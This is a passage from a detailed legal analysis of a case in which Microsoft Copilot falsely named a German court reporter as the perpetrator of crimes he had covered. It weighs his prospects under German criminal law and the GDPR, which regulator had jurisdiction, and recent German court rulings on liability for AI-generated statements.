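But such an employee would have failed to stop a statement rather than made one. German law punishes an omission only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the result. An engineer in charge of Copilot's answers might have such a duty, but a press officer who read about the complaint almost certainly would not. An engineer who orders a fix and expects it to last also hasn't accepted that the accusation will continue, even if the fix fails after three days.

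Prosecutors would have had the strongest case against an employee who knew that the stories had returned, could have stopped them and decided not to. Nothing public suggests that such a person existed. Microsoft kept changing Copilot's answers about Bernklau, which suggests that it was trying to stop the stories.

The timing of the prosecutor's decision also matters, but the order of the two complaints is unknown. If the decision came before the data-protection officer's call or letter, Microsoft may have had no employee who knew about the false statements. If it came afterwards, the prosecutor could have asked Microsoft who had received the warning and what they did. That would probably have required inquiries in Ireland or the United States, which is a lot of effort for offences that usually end in a fine.

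Defamation and slander also require the statement to reach someone other than the person it describes, and the best-documented answers went to Bernklau himself. If an SWR reporter saw the stories after they reappeared, that would have met this requirement, but the film doesn't identify who typed the query.

A newer offence, section 126a, covers the dangerous spreading of personal data, such as the reporter's address. It applies when someone publishes the data in a way that is suited and, judging by the circumstances, intended to expose the person to certain crimes. Publishing a home address beside an accusation of child abuse is arguably suited to do that, but here too there was no human being who intended it.

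Bernklau could in principle have brought a private prosecution, which German law allows for insult, defamation and slander. In a private prosecution, the victim acts as the prosecutor and the police do not investigate. He would have needed to name a defendant, so this would have helped him even less than a public prosecution.

### Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg or Ireland?

Accounts of the case point to two German data-protection authorities. Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick report that Bernklau wrote to "the region's data protection officer", which for someone in Tübingen would normally mean Baden-Württemberg's authority in Stuttgart. heise online and Bernklau point to Bavaria's.

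In Bavaria, the State Office (BayLDA) supervises data protection at private companies, according to its annual report, *14. Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2025). A separate official covers public bodies. Microsoft's German head office is in Munich, so BayLDA is almost certainly the authority that acted.

Both accounts can be right. Under the GDPR, people can complain to the authority where they live, work or believe the violation happened. Under Section 19 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, that authority must pass the complaint on to the German state where the company has its main EU establishment or, if that is abroad, to a state where the company has any establishment. A letter from Bernklau to Stuttgart could have ended up with BayLDA in Ansbach. Nobody has reported such a transfer, but it would explain the two versions and perhaps part of the delay.

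The Bavarian data-protection authority, BayLDA, could contact Microsoft but was probably not in charge. The lead authority is the Irish Data Protection Commission, because Microsoft runs its European business from Dublin. The German inquiry reportedly went to Microsoft's Dublin headquarters, but that doesn't mean the Irish regulator received the case.

If it did, the procedure would have run roughly as follows. The Irish authority investigates and keeps BayLDA informed. It then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the EU's national authorities sit, settles the dispute. This is meant to give a company one decision across the EU instead of 27, but it is very slow for someone whose home address is appearing beside a false accusation.

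The GDPR has two exceptions that could have kept the matter in Germany:

- A local authority may handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take it. The answers were about one man in Tübingen, which favours this exception, although the fault behind them could have affected anyone in the EU.
- In urgent cases, an authority may take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the others. The address and the accusation together would have made a strong case for urgency.

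There is no report that BayLDA considered either. It may have thought an informal request would be quicker, but the request worked for only three days.

BayLDA also had a heavy workload. In 2024 it had a nominal 38 posts and received roughly 6,000 complaints and tips, or about 160 per post. Complaints and tips rose by 61% to 9,746 in 2025, according to BayLDA's *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026). The office attributes part of this rise to chatbots, which make complaints easy to write. Some of the complaints contain details that a chatbot invented.

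Cross-border cases move particularly slowly. BayLDA took part in 704 of them during 2025, and 603 were still open at the end of the year. By contrast, 62% of the formal complaints it closed that year took no more than three months.

A new EU regulation will set deadlines for cross-border complaints from 2 April 2027. Authorities will normally have 15 months to decide, with up to 12 more for especially complex cases. Under those deadlines, a complaint from June 2024 would have needed a decision by September 2025, or by September 2026 at the latest. The regulation also allows an early settlement when the violation has ended. This would suit many cases, but in Bernklau's, an authority that checked Copilot during the three quiet days could easily have believed that the violation was over.

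BayLDA expects the deadlines to make its staffing problem worse. The German government and the states plan to reform the data-protection supervision of private companies by the end of 2027. With a single national authority, there would be no question of whether Bavaria or Baden-Württemberg was responsible, but cases against Microsoft would still go to Ireland.

The annual reports don't show how Bernklau's complaint ended. The contents list and keyword index of the 2024 report have no entry for Copilot, Microsoft or hallucinations. The only Microsoft product in the 2025 contents list is the email program Outlook. No published decision on the case by the authorities in Baden-Württemberg or Ireland is known. An authority may still have decided the complaint, because authorities close many complaints with a letter that only the parties see.

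### What the GDPR gave him

The GDPR covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. Copilot's answers gave Bernklau's name, town, address and telephone number, so they were personal data about him even where they described crimes he hadn't committed. Because Microsoft decided why and how Copilot produced the answers, Microsoft was the controller, the party that has to comply with the GDPR.

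Article 5 of the GDPR requires data controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Before anyone complained, Microsoft could argue about what was reasonable, since no company can check every sentence a chatbot might write about every person. After the complaint, however, Microsoft knew the name, the false claims and a query that produced them.

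Microsoft could also argue that Copilot's purpose was to write plausible text, and that the company had warned users in its terms not to rely on the chatbot. The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT had already addressed a similar argument in May 2024. It reported that users are likely to take a chatbot's answers about people as fact, and that warnings about errors are useful but don't satisfy the accuracy requirement. This view was preliminary and concerned another company's product, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a chatbot built into a search engine.

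Article 10, a stricter rule, might also apply. It allows the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where the law specifically permits it. It is less clear whether a conviction that never happened counts as such data, but it would be odd if the law protected people less against false accusations than against true ones.

Under Article 15, Bernklau could ask Microsoft for a copy of the data about him and any available information about its source. Microsoft would normally have had one month to reply. heise online doubts that the provider of a language model can comply with such a request. That doubt is reasonable for the numbers inside a model, but much less convincing for the records of a conversation. If Microsoft logged the web pages that Bing returned for "Martin Bernklau, Tübingen", it could look up that log like any other.

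Such a request might have settled whether Copilot had misread his trial reports. Nobody has reported that he made one.

Articles 16 and 17 of the GDPR give people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and unlawfully processed data erased. These rights are easiest to apply to data stored in a record. If an insurer has the wrong birth year for a customer, a clerk can change that field, and the next letter will be right because the software reads the year from it.

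Records can also be hard to delete completely. BayLDA dealt with companies that had deleted people's email addresses but kept emailing those people by mistake, because Outlook's autocomplete list still suggested the addresses. In BayLDA's view, a company has to clear that list as well. The companies had overlooked this copy, but it was in a known place and they could delete it.

Microsoft could delete the saved conversation in which Bernklau read the false accusations, but Copilot generates a new answer each time, so the deletion would not stop it from repeating them. He needed Microsoft to keep them out of future answers.

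A company can comply with an order to correct a record and prove that it has done so. It can also make a false sentence much rarer in future answers, but the sentence's absence today is little proof that it won't appear again, as the three-day fix shows.

The rights can still be useful, because an authority can define the result and leave the method to the company. For example, it could order Microsoft to stop Copilot from describing Bernklau as an offender in the cases he had reported on. Microsoft could then choose between a better filter, a note in Copilot's instructions and a block on his name. Blocking his name would be the most reliable way to comply, but it is closer to the right to restriction under Article 18 than to correction. That article lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data demand that the company stop using it while it checks.

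Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that has corrected or erased personal data to inform everyone to whom it disclosed them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Microsoft could identify signed-in users who had received the false answers, it arguably should have told them, which could have helped with a harm that is otherwise almost impossible to repair. No report mentions anyone asking Microsoft to do this.

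Article 77 of the GDPR gave Bernklau the right to complain to a data-protection authority, which had to inform him of its progress and the outcome. Article 78 let him take the authority to court if he heard nothing for three months or wanted to challenge its final decision. Article 79 let him sue the company without waiting for an authority.

Bernklau may also be able to find out what happened to his complaint. BayLDA describes a complainant who found its account of the measures it had taken too vague and asked to see the file. BayLDA refused, citing a Bavarian statute. During the lawsuit that followed, the European Court of Justice (ECJ) decided a case about the German credit agency Schufa, and BayLDA then let the complainant see the whole file. The administrative court in Ansbach has asked the ECJ whether complainants have a GDPR right to such information. Bernklau's file, if there is one,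 should contain Microsoft's promise to delete the false content. So far, that promise is known only from his own account.

### Does the model contain data about him?

Regulators and lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR's rights apply to the language model itself. The dispute became prominent in July 2024, a few weeks before SWR's report, when the Hamburg data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data.

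The Hamburg authority's argument starts with the way a model processes text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. "Bernklau" might become "Bern", "kl" and "au". In the authority's view, the trained model contains general relationships between pieces of language, with no entry about any individual. When a name appears in an answer, the model has put it together again from tokens.

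If a model contains no personal data, storing it isn't processing under the GDPR, and nobody can demand access to the model or correction of it. A company could then also use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully. But the Hamburg authority accepted that people can still demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Critics reply that the form of storage shouldn't matter. A list of patients is still personal data after it is compressed, even though the compressed file contains no readable sentence. Models can also reproduce parts of their training text. Researchers showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could produce a real person's name, address and telephone number word for word. The critics argue that if typing a question is enough to bring out such details, the model must contain them in some form.

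A copyright judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), supports the critics by analogy. The Munich regional court held that when a model memorises a text, the text is physically fixed in the model, which makes the model's version a copy. The judges accepted that the model had memorised a text if a simple prompt produced output that matched the original. A court could accept this reasoning and still side with Hamburg, though, because data-protection law depends on whether information relates to a person rather than on the copyright test of whether a work is present.

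The analogy is also weak for Bernklau's case. The Munich test compares the output with an original, but no newspaper ever printed that Bernklau had abused children, so there was no original to memorise. Relatedly, the law firm Scheja und Partner (2024) wrote in a submission to the Baden-Württemberg authority that a model will produce an answer about a person even when it has stored nothing about them, without showing how the answer came about. If Copilot misread a trial report that Bing had just found, GPT-4 may have contained nothing useful about Bernklau.

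In December 2024 the EDPB took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. It said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training text or get such data, even unintentionally, by asking ordinary questions. Authorities have to judge this for each model, and the developer has to supply the evidence.

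That is closer to the critics' position, since the test would be hard to meet for a chatbot trained on much of the web. But it leaves a lot open. BayLDA notes that the EDPB also avoided a general answer on whether companies may use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully. BayLDA considered this the most important question in practice, because most of the complaints and inquiries it had received about AI concerned organisations using well-known language models of uncertain legality. The court reporter's complaint was different because it concerned a chatbot that had called him a criminal.

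Both the Hamburg authority and its critics would have to treat Copilot's answers as personal data, so their dispute has little effect on whether Bernklau had rights against Microsoft. It does affect the extent of those rights, particularly whether he could ever demand a change to GPT-4 itself instead of a filter around it. He would probably have ended up with a filter either way, because retraining a model for one person is hardly realistic.

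German data-protection authorities have since given advice on systems closer to Copilot. In October 2025 their joint conference published guidance on retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind search-grounded answers. It treats the language model and the retrieved documents as separate parts, each with its own legal problems. According to the guidance, retrieval can make answers more accurate but doesn't fix faults in the model.

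The advice is mainly for companies and public bodies that connect a model to their own documents. If one of those documents is wrong or unlawful, they can correct or remove it, and the next answer will probably improve. Copilot used other people's web pages, which in Bernklau's case were most likely accurate. Guidance for his situation would have to cover false answers that a model produces from correct documents.

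### What an authority could have ordered

Ibrahim sees the case as a sign of major gaps in data protection. For the GDPR, the larger gap was in enforcement. Authorities can reprimand a company, order it to comply with a person's request, restrict or ban the data processing, and impose fines. Fines for violating the accuracy principle or people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

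BayLDA uses such powers against people who do something similar without AI. In one case in its 2024 report, a person posted security-camera footage in a Facebook group with 2,672 members, hoping to identify a couple they blamed for the death of a dog. The couple, who had only happened to be near the property, faced abuse online and in person. BayLDA considers such public appeals unlawful and generally fines people for them. It also fines people who publish someone's telephone number or address online without justification.

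Copilot likewise accused someone who had merely been near the events, and it added his contact details. The Facebook post, however, had a known author and audience, and BayLDA didn't have to consult Dublin about it. An authority might also find it harder to show what a company should have done to prevent a statement that nobody planned. These are good reasons for a lower fine, or for none over the first answers, but they don't explain why the authorities apparently issued no binding order after the stories had come back.

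The name block may explain why the data-protection authorities didn't do more. Once Copilot no longer answered questions about Bernklau, an authority could reasonably think that an order would add little. In September 2024 the ECJ confirmed, in a case from the German state of Hesse, that authorities don't have to use their corrective powers for every violation, for instance when the company has already fixed the problem. It is not known whether BayLDA or the Irish authority reasoned this way.

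noyb, the privacy association of the Austrian activist Max Schrems, had already complained to the Austrian data-protection authority about false personal information from ChatGPT. It later brought a Norwegian case in which the chatbot had called a man a child murderer. Such complaints are more likely to produce a general rule than a single letter from Tübingen, because an organisation can pursue them for years.

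In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would make it easier to refuse access requests made for purposes unrelated to data protection. BayLDA welcomes the idea because it sees a growing number of complaints that are really about divorces, dismissals or insurance claims. It would like lawmakers to go further and give authorities more freedom to choose which complaints they pursue.

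Another proposed change would make the definition of personal data depend more on whether the company holding the information can identify the person. That could strengthen the Hamburg view of language models, but it would make little difference to an answer that contains a man's full name and address. The amendments were still proposals when BayLDA published its report in March 2026, and no adopted version is known.

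The limit on access should not block a request from someone in Bernklau's position, because few requests fit the purpose of data protection better than asking why a company's product describes you as a criminal. With more freedom, an authority such as BayLDA might prioritise a false accusation of child abuse over a dispute about a neighbour's camera, but it might also close the file once the accusation had been absent from Copilot's answers for a few days.

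## Could he win a civil case against Microsoft?

In August 2024 SWR rated Bernklau's chances in court as slim, and his lawyer couldn't promise him a quick case or a good result. That was reasonable at the time, because German courts had barely begun to deal with false statements by AI systems. By October 2026, courts in Hamburg, Munich and Aachen had ordered AI companies to stop such statements. If Bernklau could prove what Copilot wrote in 2024, and that it would have told other people the same, he would now probably win a similar order against Microsoft, but his chances of getting money are much lower.

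### An order to stop, or money

The claim for an order rests on two sections of the German Civil Code. Section 823 protects certain rights against unlawful injury, and the courts count the general right of personality among them. Section 1004 lets owners demand that someone, such as a neighbour who keeps parking on their land, stop interfering with their property. Courts apply section 1004 to reputation by analogy, so a person can demand that someone stop making a false statement about them.

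This claim does not require anyone to be at fault. The Munich regional court explains in LG München I (2026), a judgment on Google's AI summaries, that the claim can be brought against whoever caused the interference, and also against anyone whose conduct gives reason to fear one. A civil case would therefore not fail for the reason Bernklau's criminal complaint did, which was that no real person had made the accusations.

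Money is harder to get:

| What he could ask for | What he would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An order to stop | A false statement that Microsoft must answer for, and a danger that it will recur | Proving what Copilot wrote, and that others would see it |
| Compensation for lost income | Also that Microsoft was at least negligent and that the answers cost him money | No report mentions lost work |
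| Compensation for the injury to his personality | Also fault, and a violation so serious that nothing else can make up for it | No other reader of the original answers is known |

The GDPR has its own claim for damages, which he could add to the same lawsuit.

His lawyer warned him about the cost. The loser of a German civil case normally pays the court and both sides' lawyers, on a legal scale that depends on the value of the dispute. In a case about a false statement by a chatbot, LG Hamburg (2025) set that value at €10,000. At the 2024 rates, the loser of a full first trial at that value would have paid roughly €4,500. A court might well set a higher value for an accusation of child abuse, an appeal would add to the bill, and many lawyers charge more than the scale. The total would be a lot of money for a retired journalist, but probably far less than the cost that made Brian Hood drop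 his case in Australia.

Bernklau could have sued in Germany rather than Dublin, because EU rules let people sue over an online statement in the country where they have the centre of their interests. The Munich judges relied on this rule and then applied German law, so a court in Bernklau's own region could probably have done the same.

### Two publishers and someone else's scam

The Munich case began on 20 January 2026 with a Google search for the name of a publisher's online shop and *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete offers that word to anyone who types the shop's name. The AI Overview for the search began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, connected it with two other companies, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers not to pay.

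Six days later the same search brought up a different overview with similar accusations. This one added that customers received unexpected invoices for "premium gold packages" after supposed telephone calls. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another company and didn't mention the publisher.

The publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February, by post and email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews changed, and a later version included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

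The two publishers applied for an interim injunction, a temporary order that a court can grant in urgent cases before a full trial. The court held a hearing on 23 April and gave judgment on 28 May, just over four months after the first search. A full trial with appeals can take years.

An interim injunction is harder to get for people who first try other ways, as Bernklau did. A court grants one only if the matter is urgent, which is hard to show after knowing about a statement for months without going to court. If he discovered the answers in May 2024, he may have lost this option by the time SWR broadcast its film. He could have argued that the matter became urgent again when the stories returned.

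### Why the judges held Google directly liable

German courts have long required search engines to act against someone else's unlawful page only after they learn of an obvious violation. Under direct liability, a company is responsible for a statement as its own, even if nobody has warned it. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the Munich decision as a move from the search engine rule to direct liability.

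The judges noted that the overviews, unlike a list of links, answered a question. The texts began with "Yes", arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages used, and ended with advice. Google itself had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The most important reason was that some of the claims appeared in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the two other companies or accused them of constantly changing their names. Google's text had attached true information about one business to the name of another.

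Google's most obvious defence was that an AI Overview is a form of search result. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had held in 2018 that a search company can't be expected to check every page it lists, because it has no contact with the people who wrote those pages and the internet would be hardly usable without search engines. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anybody, and people can find their way around the web with links alone.

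They also distinguished the overviews, which supplied answers, from autocomplete, which suggests questions. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice had held that a search company is in principle responsible for its suggested search terms, but normally has to act only once it knows of a possible violation.

Google then argued that users can check the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overviews to headlines. Some people read only the front page of a newspaper, so a headline that makes a complete false claim can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The overviews also made complete claims, and nothing in them suggested they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

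The Digital Services Act, the EU law that limits companies' liability for content their users store with them, didn't protect Google either, because the judges considered the overviews Google's own content. They also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some checking to disprove. The publishers couldn't sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the claims.

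However, the judges said a court might consider requiring a company to check an AI statement only after someone complains about it. They didn't have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still hadn't compared its text with the sources. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this point may matter more to search companies in practice than whose statement it is.

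### The order and the appeal

The court prohibited eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or up to six months' detention of its managers. Any fine would go to the state, and the publishers received no damages. The judges refused to limit the ban to Germany.

The publishers lost on two points. They wanted to stop the claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection agency, but they hadn't shown it was false, and the judges didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The judges also found that the overviews didn't accuse the publishers of selling subscriptions and collecting debts dubiously. That is a little surprising, since the first overview ends with almost those words about a "known scam". The court ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs.

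Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal. It argued that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). DW reported at the time that the judgment was not yet final. The Decoder's headline, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, suggests that Google had already appealed, but the article says only that it planned to. No decision on an appeal is publicly known. Any decision would come from Munich's higher regional court, not the Federal Court of Justice, which doesn't hear appeals in interim cases.

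### Have other German courts agreed?

The Kiel regional court had reached a similar result on 29 February 2024 (case 6 O 151/23), months before Bernklau's problem became widely known. The case concerned a company information website whose software collected official register notices and assigned one of them to the wrong firm. The site therefore falsely stated that the firm faced deletion from the register because it had no assets. The operator blamed a fault in a fully automatic process, but the court held it directly liable because it had chosen to publish its information that way.

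SWR's assessment in August 2024 may have been slightly too pessimistic, because the Kiel decision had already rejected the defence that no human wrote the statement. However, the software in that case wasn't a chatbot, and the false entry was on a public page.

A court in Hamburg issued the first well-known German order about a chatbot on 23 September 2025. In a public reply to a user on X, xAI's chatbot Grok had listed the campaign group Campact among organisations that depended heavily on state funding. Campact denied receiving any. The judges banned the statement without a hearing, less than seven weeks after the reply appeared. In their view, xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on the Grok account, and it made no difference that an AI had written it. They thought users would give Grok's answers particular weight because Grok's own statements describe them as based on facts.

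xAI made this easier for Campact by submitting nothing on whether the statement was true. The burden of proof was on xAI, because the claim was damaging in its context. The decision is also very short, and its reasoning on liability takes up only a few sentences.

The higher regional court in Hamm ruled on a similar error after a company's chatbot credited the company's managing directors with specialist titles that don't exist. According to CMS's *Germany*, a law firm's summary of the case, the court held on 12 May 2026 that the company would be responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data. The trial reports behind Copilot's answers about Bernklau were presumably correct too. However, the Hamm decision rests on unfair-competition law, which protects consumers and competitors from misleading business practices and wouldn't help a private person. The judges allowed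 an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so Germany's highest civil court may soon consider when a company is responsible for its chatbot's statements.

The exception is LG Berlin II (2026), in which a perfume company objected to AI answers that named cheap imitations of its scents. When users searched for "scent twins", Google's AI features listed some and linked to their sellers. The regional court rejected the application on 1 June 2026. It found that Google only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content, and neither steered the content of the answers nor gave the impression that they were part of its own commercial communication.

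The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* contrasts this ruling with the Munich one. The two courts do disagree about how much control Google has over the text, but they answered different legal questions. The question in EU trade-mark law is whether a company uses a protected name in its own advertising or other business communication, while in personality law it is who made or spread a false statement about somebody. The perfume company hadn't complained of a false statement. It had also told the court that its case was not about a failure to act after a warning, so the Berlin judges had no reason to discuss that issue, on which Microsoft is most exposed.

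Vetrugno thinks the courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich are converging on the same result, though he doesn't mention Berlin. The Aachen order of September 2026 supports that view, and it protects an individual, the doctor whom Google's AI Mode had linked to somebody else's court case. Most of these are first-instance decisions, and other German courts don't have to follow them.

### The Munich reasoning applied to Copilot

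#### Were the statements false?

Falsity would be the easiest part of the case. Whether a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau confessed to child abuse is a question of fact. In the Munich case, the judges applied a rule from criminal defamation law that requires anyone who spreads a seriously damaging claim to show that it is true. Google relied on anonymous customer reviews, which the judges found insufficient. Microsoft would have no evidence to offer, and it has never claimed that the stories were true.

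Copilot's statement that it was regrettable that a man "with such a criminal past" had a family is an opinion, and German law normally gives opinions strong protection. The Munich judges treated the word "dubious" as an opinion too, but gave it less protection because it rested on false facts and because an algorithm had produced it, so it expressed nobody's conviction. Copilot's remark also rested on false facts and came from an algorithm.

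#### Were they Microsoft's statements?

On this point, Bernklau has a better case than the publishers. A Copilot answer is less like a list of links than an AI Overview is, because the user is in a conversation and may never see ordinary search results. As far as anyone knows, no web page had accused him of these crimes. If Copilot misread his trial reports, it wrongly connected a real name to real events, as Google's AI had done with the publishers.

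If the accusation came from GPT-4's training instead, Microsoft would have even less reason to call it a search result, so Bernklau wouldn't have to prove which explanation is right.

The Munich judges relied on the fact that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users. Microsoft did the same with Copilot. It could point out that OpenAI had built the model, but Microsoft offered Copilot under its own name, wrote its standing instructions and chose what Bing passed to it.

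#### Did anyone else receive them?

This would be the hardest step because the best-documented answers went to Bernklau himself, which is also a problem for the criminal complaint. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the Hamburg judges could apply the usual standards of press law because Grok's statement had been published. Copilot's answers, by contrast, appeared in a private chat.

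The Munich evidence was fairly similar, however. It included emails in which one man sent another copies of the overviews, and a printout of a results page. For the judges, it was enough that Google showed such texts in response to a search anyone could have made. They didn't require evidence that a customer had read the accusation and believed it.

Bernklau could make the same argument, because his query contained nothing private and any neighbour could have typed it. Section 1004 also covers interference that hasn't happened yet, but a court presumes a danger of repetition only after a violation. If his own chat doesn't count as one, he would have to show that Copilot was about to give the stories to other people. Even one witness who saw the answer on another computer in 2024, perhaps SWR's reporter, would therefore help him greatly.

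Someone in the same position today should ask a few friends to run the search on their own devices, without a leading question, and to save the full screen with the date and any links.

#### Could it happen again?

The Munich judges held that there was still a danger of repetition after Google's overviews changed. Google hadn't promised to pay a penalty for future breaches, and it said it couldn't rule out that the algorithms would produce the old claims again.

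Microsoft's position is worse because the false stories did return, after about three days. Bernklau says Microsoft also never responded to his lawyer's demand for a promise to stop. German courts usually require such a promise, backed by a penalty, as proof that the danger of repetition is over. The later block on his name wouldn't normally be enough, since Microsoft could lift it at any time.

A court order would cover statements that mean the same thing in different words. But the claims that Bernklau was the child abuser, the escaped hostage-taker and the undertaker are different accusations, so he would have to list each one. If Copilot then produced a fourth false accusation, he would probably have to go back to court.

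#### Did he accept the risk?

Copilot's terms described the service as being for entertainment, and Bernklau may have agreed to them by using it, but they are unlikely to defeat his claim. German law doesn't enforce standard terms that are so unusual that customers need not expect them, or that put customers at an unreasonable disadvantage. A clause allowing a company to call its own customers child abusers would fail both tests. Microsoft's terms had no such clause. In 2024, their passage on defamation covered only what users later did with the material.

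Terms also bind only the people who accept them. The damage to Bernklau's reputation would come from a neighbour reading the answer, and the neighbour can't give up Bernklau's rights by accepting the terms.

Microsoft could use the terms more modestly, as evidence that users don't take Copilot's answers as fact. The Munich judges stressed that nothing in Google's overviews indicated they might be unreliable. If Copilot showed a clear warning about mistakes beside its answers, Microsoft could distinguish its case from Google's. But a general warning gives Microsoft little protection when the answer is a specific, believable story about a man, with his real address beneath it.

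### Microsoft's best replies

Microsoft's strongest defence would probably be that nobody else is known to have read the answers and that Bernklau can't produce a full record of them. A company can dispute what its chatbot wrote to one person on one afternoon, especially if the answers changed from hour to hour. The Munich publishers used emails and a sworn statement to make their facts credible, which is enough in an interim case, but a full trial requires full proof. The Munich judges doubted whether Google could simply plead ignorance of what its own product had displayed, and a court might likewise expect Microsoft to explain what its logs showed.

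Microsoft could also argue that it had to check Copilot's answers only after a complaint, a possibility the Munich judges left open. This is a good defence for the first weeks but a poor one after the stories came back.

Microsoft could add that it can't guarantee what a language model will write, so it could safely obey an order only by blocking his name, which would also block lawful information about him. Grünecker makes a similar point in favour of the Berlin approach, warning that liability for every answer would encourage companies to remove too much. The concern is genuine, but German courts fine a company for breaching an order only if it is at fault. If Microsoft had done everything that could reasonably be expected and the accusation still appeared once, it should not have to pay.

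A more technical objection is that the GDPR might displace the German claim. The Munich judges noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, but they didn't apply it because the publishers were companies. That reasoning wouldn't cover Bernklau, who is a natural person. The European Court of Justice weakened this objection in September 2025, when it held that the GDPR doesn't stop national law from allowing court orders against future violations.

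### Mark Walters lost his case

On 19 May 2025, a state court in Georgia dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI without a trial. Thorne's article is wrong that he won.

ChatGPT had made the embezzlement claim when a journalist asked it about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. The journalist soon established that the claim was false and never published it.

The judge gave several reasons, each enough on its own. The answer couldn't reasonably be understood as a statement of fact, because ChatGPT had warned about mistakes and this reader hadn't believed it. As a public figure, Walters had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, but he hadn't even shown that OpenAI was negligent. He had also suffered no loss that he could be compensated for.

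Most of this would matter much less to a German court deciding whether to order Microsoft to stop. Such an order requires neither fault nor financial loss, and the Munich judges rejected the argument that readers know they should check. Walters, however, wanted damages, and if Bernklau did too, he would face some of the same problems, because he knew at once that the stories were false and has described no lost income.

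Bernklau has one advantage over Walters, who never asked OpenAI to correct the statement: Microsoft already knew about the false stories when they reappeared. Negligence is enough for damages under section 823, so an inadequate fix could make Microsoft liable even though it would be unlikely to lead to a prosecution. A German judge might award some damages for the days or weeks after the stories reappeared, if Bernklau could show that someone else had read them in that time.

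Claims from 2024 normally expire at the end of 2027, so he could still sue. A court order would change little while Copilot refuses to answer questions about him, but it would let him ask the court to fine Microsoft if a later version repeated the false stories.
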